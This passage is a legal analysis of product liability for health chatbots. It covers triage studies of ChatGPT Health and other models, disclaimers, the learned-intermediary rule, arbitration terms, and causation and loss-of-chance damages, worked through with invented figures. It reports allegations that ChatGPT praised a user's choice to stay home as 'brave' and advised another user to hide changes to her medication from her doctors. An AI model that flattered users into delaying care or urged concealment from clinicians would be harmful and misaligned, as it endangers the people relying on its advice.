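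An example with invented numbers illustrates how large that loss could be. Suppose that one health conversation in 1,000 involves an emergency, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of emergencies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 950 emergencies, miss 50 and raise 19,980 false alarms. If each alarm ended the conversation, about 21 people would lose an ordinary answer for every emergency caught. The system would also cut off the 950 people whose emergencies it had caught.

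**Emergency escalation.** With the same detector, the chatbot could instead tell the user to call an ambulance or go to hospital now before answering the question. False alarms would still frighten people and send some to hospital unnecessarily, but everyone would still get an answer. This is the best alternative for the woman with the headache because it directly addresses her injury and keeps most of the product's benefits. A lawyer who proposed it would also need to know how often existing chatbots already escalate.

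### The triage study of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's dedicated health product within days of its launch in January. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one with measurements such as laboratory results. They collected 960 responses by running each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. Three doctors had decided how urgently each patient needed care, on a scale from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

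Half the vignettes had a single correct answer. On these, ChatGPT Health was right 93 per cent of the time when the patient needed a doctor within weeks, but only 35 per cent of the time when the patient could safely stay at home and 48 per cent of the time in emergencies. In the other 52 per cent of emergency responses (33 of 64), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Those 64 responses came from only four vignettes about two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran 128 tests on stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery, and ChatGPT Health sent every patient to the emergency department. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer concluded that the product seemed to do better in emergencies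 than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer added that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because changing details such as race had barely affected the answers.

The product's crisis banner, which offers a suicide helpline, appeared inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 runs without laboratory results and in none of the 16 runs that included normal results. A claimant could use this finding to show that OpenAI had built an escalation feature that did not work reliably. The study also weakens the case for limiting the information a chatbot has about its user, since including measurements raised overall accuracy from 55 to 78 per cent, though it did not reduce the errors in emergencies.

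OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), OpenAI also argued that it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it while work on safety continued. The argument about limited access stopped applying in July, when OpenAI opened its health feature to American adults generally. The company told Pulse that it continuously updates the model. Frequent updates make a test go out of date quickly, but they also suggest that OpenAI can change the design without great difficulty.

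The objection about follow-up questions is fair. Unlike ordinary users, the researchers required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked for more information (Ramaswamy et al., 2026, supplementary material).

### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the 60 vignettes on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17 per cent of responses. The figure was 50 per cent when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21 per cent when they asked for a single-letter reply to the same rewritten messages.

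Most of this variation probably comes from the scoring. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to see someone the same day, often adding to go straight to the emergency department if a test came back high or she could not do the test. The scorers had to classify this advice as "24 to 48 hours". A doctor who checked a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the models wrote a new answer for each format, so the advice itself may have changed as well as the score.

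In court, OpenAI's expert would use this retest to challenge the 52 per cent figure. It would be much less useful against the woman with the headache. Her chatbot didn't tell her to seek care that day or name a condition that would have sent her to hospital that evening, so nobody could blame the scoring.

The retest also contains some evidence for an alternative design. When the researchers added an instruction to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed care, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 to 87 per cent in the other formats. They ran this test only once, so an expert would have to repeat it, but adding an instruction costs far less than retraining a model.

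Winters's lawyers cite the triage study and describe ChatGPT Health as built on GPT-4o's "foundational architecture", but the researchers' log records a version of GPT-5 mini. The study came out in February 2026, so it cannot show what OpenAI knew when Winters collapsed in July 2025. It could help people injured after that publication prove that the company had notice of the problem.

### Older models and newer ones

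A test of a retired model is more relevant to the claims by Winters and Samuel Nelson's parents. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 ordinary questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", to four chatbots in late 2024. Doctors who did not know which chatbot wrote each answer judged 5 per cent of Claude's answers unsafe and 13 per cent of GPT-4o's. Only one doctor graded each question, so some ratings may reflect an individual's opinion. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times before Winters's collapse. The figures are out of date for today's chatbots, but the claims concern GPT-4o, and an expert could cite Claude's lower rate as evidence that a safer design was feasible at the time.

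More recent models still miss emergencies. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems through the companies' public websites. Of the 50 questions that described emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. The chatbots answered in their own words, so OpenAI's complaint about forced letters doesn't apply, but its complaint about follow-up questions still does. With only 50 emergencies, the exact under-triage rates are uncertain.

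### Compared with what?

Draelos and colleagues compared each answer with what a board-certified doctor would write. That is a demanding baseline, and many people who ask a chatbot cannot easily see a doctor. An older paper, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, used records of 37 emergency department patients to test the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT against two online symptom checkers. In that test, the GPT-4 version was about as safe as the checker from WebMD, a popular health website. It gave unsafe advice in eight cases, WebMD's checker in seven and the Ada app in five.

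The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict in the headache case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have her symptoms and follow whatever advice they get.

| Source of advice | People who wait at home | How the free chatbot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | 40 | – |
| Nurse on a telephone line | 10 | Four times as many wait |
| Best rival chatbot | 15 | More than twice as many wait |
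| Web search | 150 | About a quarter as many wait |
| No advice | 400 | A tenth as many wait |

The developer would cite the last row and say that its chatbot sends 360 more people to hospital than giving no advice would. Even if that is true, it does not answer the claim, because the risk-utility test compares a design with other feasible designs for the same kind of product. The right baseline is therefore normally the best rival, along with any safer version the developer could have released. The rival must also be comparable in other ways. If it misses fewer emergencies only because it sends everyone with a headache to hospital, the developer can fairly point to the drawbacks of that caution.

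The other baselines matter to different parts of the case. Comparing the product with no advice, or with a web search, helps a jury to value its benefits. The nurse is the natural comparison if a court applies a professional standard of care, especially for the hospital chatbot if the hospital introduced it to replace her. The chatbot that refused to answer is no worse than no advice, as long as its refusal did not reassure anyone, but it compares very poorly with a rival that tells people to call an ambulance.

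### From an error rate to one answer

Suppose the woman proves that the free chatbot misses 40 of these headaches in 1,000 and the best rival misses 15. She has good evidence of a defective design, but she also has to connect the defect to her own injury. Some of the people whom the chatbot failed would have fared no better with the rival. If *p* is the chatbot's failure rate and *q* the rival's, the probability that the rival would have given the right advice in a case where the chatbot failed is at least

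1 − *q*/*p*

Here that is 1 − 15/40, or 62.5 per cent, which would meet the civil standard of more likely than not if her case was typical of the chatbot's failures. If the rival had missed 30, the minimum would be only 25 per cent, and she would need other evidence. The statistics alone are enough only when the chatbot fails more than twice as often as the alternative.

An average can also hide the error rate for the condition at issue. Across all the vignettes with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 9 per cent of responses, but the rate was 88 per cent for the asthma patient and zero for the stroke patient. A jury could not learn from the 9 per cent figure, or from the widely cited 52 per cent, how the product handled a sudden severe headache, because the study did not test that emergency. The closest one it tested was meningitis, with headache, fever and a stiff neck,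 and ChatGPT Health got all 32 of those responses right. OpenAI could therefore cite the study in its defence.

The woman's lawyers would do better to test her own message. An engineer cannot repeat a car crash exactly, but can send the same words to the same model 1,000 times. If the chatbot suggested migraine and rest in 900 of the replies, its low average error rate would be no defence, because the design reliably failed people who described their symptoms as she did. If it did so in only five, the developer could argue that the design nearly always worked and she was unlucky. Chatbots do sometimes answer the same question differently. When Xiao and colleagues asked every question a second time, ChatGPT-5.5's two answers differed in a clinically meaningful way or contradicted each other for nine of 150 questions, and Grok 4.1's did for 23.

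A rare bad answer might instead support a claim for a manufacturing defect, which means that a product departed from its maker's own design. The buyer of a kettle with a cracked handle can bring this claim without proposing a better kettle. The woman could argue that her answer likewise departed from the developer's published rules for the model. The developer would reply that nothing was broken, since a language model that picks likely words will sometimes pick bad ones. The developer may defeat the comparison with the kettle this way, but would also concede that the danger is part of the design.

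To repeat her message fairly, her experts need the version of the model she used, with the same hidden instructions and settings. Outsiders cannot get these from a public website, where Xiao and colleagues could confirm only the model's displayed name. Winters's experts would also need his stored memories and earlier messages. Because OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o, they will need the company to supply a working copy. If a court ordered OpenAI to destroy the model before trial, some of the best evidence in his case would be lost.

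## Warnings, disclaimers and the learned-intermediary rule

A claimant who cannot prove that a safer design was feasible may still win by proving that the developer failed to warn users of a danger it knew or could have known about. This failure to warn can make a product defective even if it works as its maker intended. In strict liability claims, California courts consider what scientists knew or could have known at the time, while in negligence claims they consider whether a reasonable company would have given the warning. OpenAI will struggle to deny knowledge in either kind of claim, because it displays a label saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

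### What a warning must do

A warning helps only if it names the danger, reaches the person at risk and would have changed what they did. Courts developed much of this law in cases about medicines, including two about Wyeth Laboratories' live-virus polio vaccine.

Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old man, took Wyeth's polio vaccine at a public clinic in Montana in March 1963. He had symptoms of polio within 30 days and never regained the use of his legs. Six months before he took the vaccine, the US Surgeon General had put the risk of catching polio from it at less than one case per million doses. Wyeth argued that so small a risk needed no warning, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968). The judges considered the severity of the possible harm as well as its likelihood. They also noted that an adult like Davis had about the same tiny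 chance of catching polio naturally, so a sensible person might have declined the vaccine.

By this reasoning, a developer cannot justify failing to warn users just by showing that dangerous answers are rare. A dangerous answer can lead to a user's death, and a user who knows about the danger can often avoid it by calling a nurse.

It is harder to prove that a user would have acted on a warning. Anita Reyes was eight months old when a nurse in Mission, Texas, gave her Wyeth's polio vaccine in 1970. About two weeks later she fell ill with polio, and a jury awarded her father $200,000. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), the Fifth Circuit presumed that her parents would have read a warning and acted on it, unless Wyeth could show otherwise. The judges thought any testimony from her mother about what she would have done would be speculative and self-serving.

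Courts applying California law have been reluctant to presume that a warning would have changed a plaintiff's behaviour, so Winters may have to prove it. OpenAI can point out that he stayed at home even though people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital. His lawyers would answer that he stayed there because ChatGPT had called his choice brave.

The presumption also has a limit, which the Fifth Circuit illustrated with an earlier Texas case. A man was refilling his car's air conditioner when a can of refrigerant exploded in his hand. He admitted that he had not read the label, and the jury refused to find that a missing warning had caused his injury. A user who never noticed the warning at the bottom of a chatbot's screen would have the same difficulty arguing that it should have said more. She would have a stronger argument that the warning belonged in the answer itself,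 because she read the answer.

### What "can make mistakes" leaves out

The woman in the headache case probably saw the on-screen reminder to check important facts, but it did not mention that the chatbot sometimes tells people with emergencies to stay at home. It also gave her no reason to check this particular answer, which suggested that her headache was not serious. A better warning would have told her to call an ambulance for sudden or severe symptoms instead of relying on the chatbot.

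The developer would reply that companies need not warn about well-known dangers, and that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. But a person can know that a chatbot gets dates and sums wrong without suspecting that it plays down emergencies. Vague warnings can also do harm. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey cited research on drug advertisements which found that consumers often took general warnings, such as advice to see a doctor, as reassurance that their condition was treatable. The chatbot's advice to see a doctor if the pain persisted may have similarly reassured the woman, because it implied that she could safely wait.

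"Not intended for diagnosis or treatment" states the product's purpose but does not mention any danger. OpenAI published it alongside an offer of help with test results, and few users could say where understanding a result ends and diagnosis begins. Courts also consider how a company promotes its product. Wyeth had given the clinics a fact sheet, written before the Surgeon General's report, that described the vaccine as completely safe for all ages, and the Ninth Circuit counted those reassurances against the company. The court also cited a California case in which heavy promotion of a drug could cancel out the warning on its leaflet. This is a particular problem for the developer of the linked product, which advertises a use that its disclaimer rules out.

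Even an excellent warning may not defeat a design-defect claim. The 1965 restatement treats a product as safe if it is safe for anyone who follows its warning, but under the 1998 restatement, a maker cannot rely on a warning if it could reasonably have designed the danger out. If the developer could reasonably have made the chatbot refer emergencies to human help, a better warning would not have excused its failure to do so.

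### Fewer disclaimers, and readers who trust the answers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often AI models state that they are not medical professionals. The researchers collected 500 questions based on what patients commonly search for online, a fifth of them about emergencies. They put each question three times to models from 2022 to 2025. The only model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included a disclaimer in 26.3 per cent of its answers. The average was 12.4 per cent for models from 2023, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1 per cent of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8 per cent of those about emergencies and 2.5 per cent of those about drugs.

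The decline in disclaimers does not prove that the answers became more dangerous. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so a reply that only told the user to call an ambulance would have counted as having none. They also tested the models through developer interfaces (APIs), which do not show the labels on the companies' own websites. Their results for medical images are harder to interpret, because they give an average disclaimer rate of 1.05 per cent for 2025 but report that one of the four models from that year, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included a disclaimer with 26 to 69 per cent of images, depending on the type.

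A claimant can still use the trend, because a company whose older models often included a disclaimer cannot easily argue that including one was impractical. Winters instead alleges that the disclaimers became rarer as he kept using ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues tested single questions and left the effect of a model's memory to future research, so their results do not confirm his graph.

Restoring the disclaimers might not change what users do. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. Physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's replies. The researchers then ran three experiments, each with about 100 members of the public. In the first, participants correctly guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written a reply about half the time. In the second, participants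 judged 87 per cent of the inaccurate AI replies valid, compared with 81 per cent of the doctors' replies, a difference that could be due to chance. They said they were about as likely to follow the inaccurate AI replies as the doctors' replies.

The third experiment is the most relevant to disclaimers. Each participant saw a label attributing the replies to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted the accurate AI replies more when the label attributed them to a doctor, but the labels did not significantly affect their trust in the inaccurate ones.

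*NEJM AI* published the study in 2025, when GPT-3 was already an old model. The participants were imagining themselves as patients, and some of the doctors' replies were hasty forum posts that anyone might have rated poorly. A label that names the source also doesn't warn of a particular danger, so a specific warning might work better.

Both sides can use these results in court. A claimant would cite them to argue that developers should have expected people to trust bad answers. OpenAI would argue that a disclaimer would have changed nothing, so leaving it out did not cause the injury. That argument is risky for the company, because if disclaimers do not protect users, its own disclaimers are a weak defence and the jury has more reason to examine the design.

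### OpenAI's change of policy

OpenAI's usage policies of 29 October 2025 also prohibited people from using ChatGPT for "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Several news reports said this meant ChatGPT would stop giving such advice. OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, denied it, writing that the clause was "not a new change to our terms" and that the model's behaviour was unchanged (quoted in Kanchwala, 2025, *No change in our terms*). A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* with a print date of 3 October already contains the clause, so the wording was public before the update.

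Lawyers saw the clause as an attempt to move responsibility to users. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* interprets the revisions as meant to limit OpenAI's liability for answers ChatGPT would keep giving. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Brenda Leong says people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is not their doctor. But a policy page is a poor warning, because few users will read it and those who do can see that ChatGPT answers medical questions anyway. Nelson died and Winters collapsed before the October update, so OpenAI would have to rely on earlier versions of the policy in their cases.

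OpenAI has since narrowed the clause. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a licensed professional. A woman who asks ChatGPT about her own headache no longer breaks this rule, so in future cases OpenAI will find it harder to argue that asking was misuse. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot with no nurse or doctor involved may well break it. If OpenAI supplied the model, it could then try to recover from the hospital some of what it had to pay the patient. The clause would not reduce what the patient could claim.

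### Terms of use and arbitration

The terms of use that people accept when they open an account could affect a claim more than any label. According to *OpenAI Terms of Use*, a summary by the terms-monitoring service ConductAtlas, users must bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, with no jury, unless they opt out within 30 days. The terms also cap OpenAI's total liability at $100 or whatever the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, so the cap for someone on the free plan would be $100. For users outside the United States, ConductAtlas quotes a clause that puts any use of ChatGPT's answers at their "sole risk".

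The $100 cap probably would not hold against a product liability claim. American courts generally do not let sellers use contract terms to avoid or reduce liability when a defective product physically injures a consumer, and European Union law also bars such terms. Companies have more freedom to limit liability for negligence. Adults can usually waive a gym's liability for ordinary carelessness, for example, but California does not enforce waivers of gross negligence, or releases like the hospital's in *Tunkl*. Whether the cap could hold therefore depends partly on whether a chatbot is a product. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) notes that the disclaimers in Character.AI's terms of service did not prevent the product ruling in *Garcia*.

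A clause about "sole risk" is also weak evidence that the user knew the risk. Anita Reyes's mother, who mainly spoke Spanish, had signed a form releasing the state of Texas from liability for the vaccination. The form did not mention polio. Wyeth argued that she had accepted the risk by signing it, but the Fifth Circuit held that nobody can accept a risk they do not know about.

Arbitration is a bigger obstacle. Federal law requires courts to enforce most arbitration agreements, and in *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012) the US Supreme Court held that states could not exempt injury and death claims against nursing homes from this rule. An arbitrator applies the same injury law as a judge and can award full damages. But the hearing is usually private, there is little chance of appeal, and the decision does not bind later cases. If every health claim went to arbitration, courts might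 never decide how the law applies to chatbots.

A user can resist arbitration by arguing that the company never gave her clear notice of the terms, or that she was a child when she accepted them. Relatives may have a better argument, because California courts have generally held that an arbitration agreement does not bind family members who sue for their own loss after a death, with an exception for some medical malpractice claims. Nelson's parents could therefore keep their wrongful death claim in court even if the claim they inherited from him went to arbitration. Winters survived and is suing for himself, so he would be more likely to have to arbitrate if he accepted the clause.

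### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned-intermediary rule, American courts usually accept a warning to the doctor in place of one to the patient for prescription drugs and medical devices. Under section 6(d) of the 1998 restatement, a drug or device is not reasonably safe if its maker fails to give reasonable warnings to the health-care providers who are in a position to reduce its risks. The maker must warn the patient directly when it knows, or has reason to know, that those providers will not be in that position.

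The main justification for the rule is that a doctor knows both the drug and the patient, and can decide whether one suits the other. In *Perez*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey listed further reasons: direct warnings might undermine patients' trust in their doctors, drug makers once had no practical way to reach patients, and the information is complicated. Bexis (2026), who blogs for lawyers defending drug and device companies, quotes a court's view that general information from a manufacturer "cannot explain the complex intricacies of the human body". This reasoning fits a consumer health chatbot less well, because its developer offers to apply general medical knowledge to one person's symptoms, which the court thought only a doctor could do.

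The rule did not protect Wyeth in the polio cases because no doctor had weighed the risks for each patient. A pharmacist ran the clinic where Davis took the vaccine. Wyeth had told the local medical society about the risk, and the society had decided to go ahead. In *Reyes*, the nurse had read Wyeth's leaflet, but it was not the clinic's practice to pass the warning on. Both courts held that Wyeth had to warn the patients itself or make sure that somebody else did. The Fifth Circuit added that Wyeth had reason to know that clinics treated people in "assembly line" fashion, because this was common knowledge in the industry.

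*Perez* goes further, because the women in that case had seen a doctor or nurse. They had used Norplant, a contraceptive implant that Wyeth advertised on television and in women's magazines. They alleged that none of the advertisements mentioned the pain and scarring that removal could cause. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a company that markets a drug directly to consumers cannot rely solely on its warnings to doctors. The industry had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, so drug companies could not credibly argue that they had no way to reach patients.

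Few courts have followed *Perez*. The defence firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007) knew of no other court that had adopted the *Perez* exception for advertising. The Fifth Circuit had already applied the learned-intermediary rule to Norplant under Texas law. Users of the free chatbot and the linked product can rely on the older and better accepted reasoning of *Davis* and *Reyes*, because no clinician stood between them and the developer.

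### AI behind a doctor, and AI in place of one

Etkin and Joralemon apply the learned-intermediary rule to AI that advises on prescription drugs, and they reach different results depending on who receives the advice. When the AI advises a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a patient's electronic record, the doctor still decides what to prescribe, so the rule may protect the developer from a patient's failure-to-warn claim. OpenAI's *Service terms* for ChatGPT for Healthcare fit this arrangement because they tell users to verify its information and exercise independent professional judgement about patients. The developer must still warn the doctor adequately. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), California's supreme court made it easier for patients to sue over a poor warning. Xu (2026) explains in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* that a patient need not prove that a stronger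 warning would have changed the doctor's recommendation. She can instead show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment.

When a chatbot advises patients directly, there is no doctor to justify the learned-intermediary rule. Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the developer then owes its duty to the patient, although they think courts have yet to settle whether strict liability, negligence or some other theory should apply. They cite a published test in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the Covid-19 drug Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil. Taken together, the two can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, which a prescriber, unlike a patient, would be expected to know.

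Etkin and Joralemon also answer the objection that people have always brought bad information from websites to their doctors. A chatbot fits its advice to the user's question, tends to agree with her and lets her question its reasoning. Shekar and colleagues also found that readers cannot reliably distinguish a chatbot's answers from a doctor's. These differences support a duty to warn, but they do not show that chatbots are less accurate than websites, and Etkin and Joralemon do not claim this.

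The rule may not suit AI used by clinicians either. In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, Tschider (2025) argues that injured patients will go without fair compensation more often if courts rely on doctors' expertise and on federal regulators. She objects that doctors cannot vet a system whose reasoning they cannot see. Xu adds that the developer may be better able than the doctor to detect some errors. In one of Xu's hypothetical cases, a hospital's AI system recommends antibiotics based on laboratory results that do not exist, and the clinician follows the recommendation.

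Doctors already prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, relying on trials that show how often each side effect occurs, so opacity cannot be the whole problem. A language model's errors can change with the wording of a question, so its developer may be unable to tell doctors which answers to distrust. How much this matters depends on the task. If the headache chatbot had sent "probably a migraine" to an emergency doctor, she would have noticed the mistake from her own training. She would be much less likely to notice an invented laboratory result, especially if she was using the system because she had no time to read the record herself.

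### Whether doctors must ask about chatbots

Etkin and Joralemon think the more urgent consequence is that doctors may have to ask patients whether they have taken advice from AI. This duty would come from ordinary malpractice law, not the learned-intermediary rule. They cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5 per cent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medicines because of its answers.

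American clinicians should already ask what their patients are taking, including supplements and herbal remedies. Etkin and Joralemon argue that this can miss a drug the patient has stopped taking, one she is thinking of trying, or a diagnosis she has reached with a chatbot. They suggest that the doctor briefly ask about AI use at the start of an appointment, then assess the AI's advice independently and record her reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Patients may not mention using AI unless asked. In a survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29 per cent said that no patient had ever told them about using it.

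No court ruling that they cite imposes this duty to ask on doctors. Courts would be more likely to impose it as asking became normal, and a single question is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Asking would not always work. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes to her epilepsy medicine from her doctors, so she might not have answered truthfully. The duty would also help developers, because they could try to shift part of the loss to a doctor who had not asked. Etkin and Joralemon also foresee that, as medical AI improves, doctors may face claims for failing to consult it.

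### Users with a doctor, and hospital chatbots

Many people who consult a chatbot also have a doctor, but a doctor who has not weighed the chatbot's risks for that patient is not a learned intermediary. Winters had several doctors, but ChatGPT advised him at home between appointments. A developer would have a better argument if a doctor had recommended a particular chatbot, explained its limits and read the conversations. Even then, a New Jersey court could apply *Perez* if the company had advertised the chatbot to the public.

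The developer of the hospital chatbot would argue that the hospital, as a medical institution, can warn its own patients. Wyeth made a similar argument in *Davis*, and one of the three judges agreed that telling the medical society was enough. The other two held that a maker cannot leave the choice to its immediate purchaser when no doctor will weigh the risks for each patient. In their view, Wyeth had to give the warning itself or oblige the purchaser to give it.

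The developer could therefore protect itself with a contract that requires the hospital to tell patients that no clinician reads the exchange and that they should call an ambulance for sudden or severe symptoms. A general requirement to involve a licensed professional would help less, particularly if the developer knew that hospitals were ignoring it. A hospital that writes its own instructions, adds documents or trains the model further might also have changed the system so much that it should take more of the blame, but Xu treats this as an open question.

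### Doctronic, and AI as the intermediary

Utah's pilot with Doctronic could remove doctors from some prescription renewals. It covers a fixed list of drugs for chronic conditions and excludes controlled substances. Axios reported that in the first phase a human had to review and approve every renewal. If that person is a clinician who examines each case, drug makers and Doctronic can both argue that a learned intermediary was present. The argument is weaker if the reviewer approves hundreds of renewals an hour, because that would look more like the clinic in *Reyes*.

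If a later phase removed the reviewer, a drug maker could still point to the doctor who first prescribed the medicine. But the patient may have developed kidney disease or started another drug since then. A company that knew nobody was checking for such changes might have to warn patients directly. Etkin and Joralemon set Doctronic aside as a narrower pathway that raises separate questions about licensing and companies practising medicine.

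A drug maker might respond that the AI itself is the intermediary. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* advises drug makers to keep relying on the rule, but suggests AI may arguably be acting as an intermediary between them and patients. The argument has some force if courts look only at the task, because an AI system with the patient's records could compare them with every warning on the drug's label, which a busy doctor may not have time to do.

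In *Saray Perez & et als vs Wyeth Laboratories, & et als*, the earlier appeal in the Norplant case, New Jersey judges accepted a nurse as an intermediary because the law authorised her to prescribe and insert the implant. An AI system could qualify on that basis only if a state gave it similar authority, and Utah's pilot is a step towards that.

Even if an AI system had authority to prescribe, a patient could lose her claim against the drug maker without gaining one against anybody else if a court accepted the system as an intermediary too early. When courts excuse a drug maker from warning a patient, her doctor must still inform her, and she can sue him for malpractice if he does not. No court has yet held an AI system or its developer to the same duty.

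## Causation and the user's share of the blame

Even if the developer broke a duty, it is liable to the woman with the headache only if the breach caused her injury. Her claim can fail on any of four questions the court has to decide: what the chatbot told her, whether she acted on it, whether better advice would have changed what she did, and whether acting differently would have changed the outcome.

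If the conversation survives, it shows what the chatbot said. It is less clear whether she followed the advice, because many people with a bad headache would lie down in the dark anyway. Bowen Wan's parents must similarly show that their daughter followed the tapering schedule that, Law360 reports, they accuse ChatGPT of designing. Pharmacy records and the level of the drug in her blood might help.

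The woman asked because she was worried, and nothing suggests she would have ignored an instruction to call an ambulance. Samuel Nelson's parents have a harder argument to make, because ChatGPT had warned him about dangerous mixtures earlier in his last conversation. OpenAI can argue that another warning would not have stopped him.

### But-for causation and California's "substantial factor"

The usual test of causation is whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Since *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), California courts have worded the question differently for juries, asking whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial.

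The substantial-factor test is usually no easier to satisfy than the but-for test. Under California's standard jury instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, and in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) the state's supreme court said that the test includes the but-for test. The main exception is for two causes that were each enough on their own, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house. The wording does make clear to jurors that a harm can have several causes. If Nelson would have survived without the sedative, the alleged recommendation to take it can be a substantial factor in his death even though he had also been drinking.

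### The headache case in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 of every 100 patients with her kind of bleed recover well if they get prompt care, and 45 do if they wait a day. Of the 55 who fare badly after waiting, 30 would have fared badly anyway and 25 would have recovered well with prompt care. She is one of the 55, but nobody can tell which group she belongs to. The probability that the delay caused her bad outcome is therefore 25/55, or about 45 per cent. She has to show that the delay more likely than not caused it, so she gets no compensation.

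As with the failure rates of rival chatbots, statistics alone are enough to prove causation only if one rate is more than double the other. A federal appeals court applied this rule under California law in 1995, in a case about a pregnancy drug and birth defects. Here, delay would have to more than double the rate of bad outcomes, assuming that prompt care harms nobody who would have recovered after a delay. In *Probabilistic Tort Law*, Pressman (2026) works through the same percentages and shows how sharply the rule divides similar cases. In *McBride v. United States* (1972), for example, negligence raised a heart patient's risk of death from 15 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent, which was enough for full damages. In the headache case, the woman would receive full damages if 61 patients in 100 fared badly after delay instead of 55.

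Evidence about her own injury can replace these averages. After the first bleed, she typed a clear description of her headache, and now she has trouble finding words. Her lawyer would show a neurologist that message as evidence that her speech was damaged later. The developer's expert would answer that a first bleed can cause further damage days afterwards, even with prompt treatment.

Uncertainty about what the user would have done with proper advice can also weaken a good medical case. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that prompt care would have prevented her injury, and a 75 per cent chance that proper advice would have sent her to hospital. Each is more likely than not, but if they are independent, the chance that both are true is only 45 per cent. Judges rarely tell jurors to multiply probabilities like this, but a defence expert may well present the calculation.

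### Damages for a lost chance

Many American courts relax the all-or-nothing rule in medical cases. Under the loss-of-chance rule, a patient who cannot prove that negligence caused the bad outcome can recover partial damages for the lost chance of a better one. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts jury found that a doctor's negligence had raised a patient's risk of dying from stomach cancer from 62.5 per cent to at least 95 per cent. His family could not have shown that he would probably have lived with proper care, but the state's highest court upheld a partial award.

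Courts nearly always calculate the award by subtraction. Delay cut the woman's chance of recovery from 70 to 45 per cent, so she would get 25 per cent of her damages. Pressman and some other scholars prefer a ratio, which would give her 25/55, or about 45 per cent. Their method makes total damages equal the total harm caused by delay. If each injury is worth $1 million, delay causes $25 million of harm among 100 such patients. The 55 who do not recover would receive $13.75 million in total under subtraction and $25 million under the ratio. Subtraction would produce the right total only if the 45 who recovered could also claim for the risk they had run.

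| Rule | Award if 55 in 100 fare badly after delay | Award if 61 in 100 fare badly after delay |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | $0 | $1 million |
| Loss of chance, by subtraction | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Loss of chance, by ratio | $455,000 | $1 million |
| Pressman's proposal | $455,000 | $508,000 |

The last row differs because Pressman would award partial damages in every injury case, including those that claimants now win in full.

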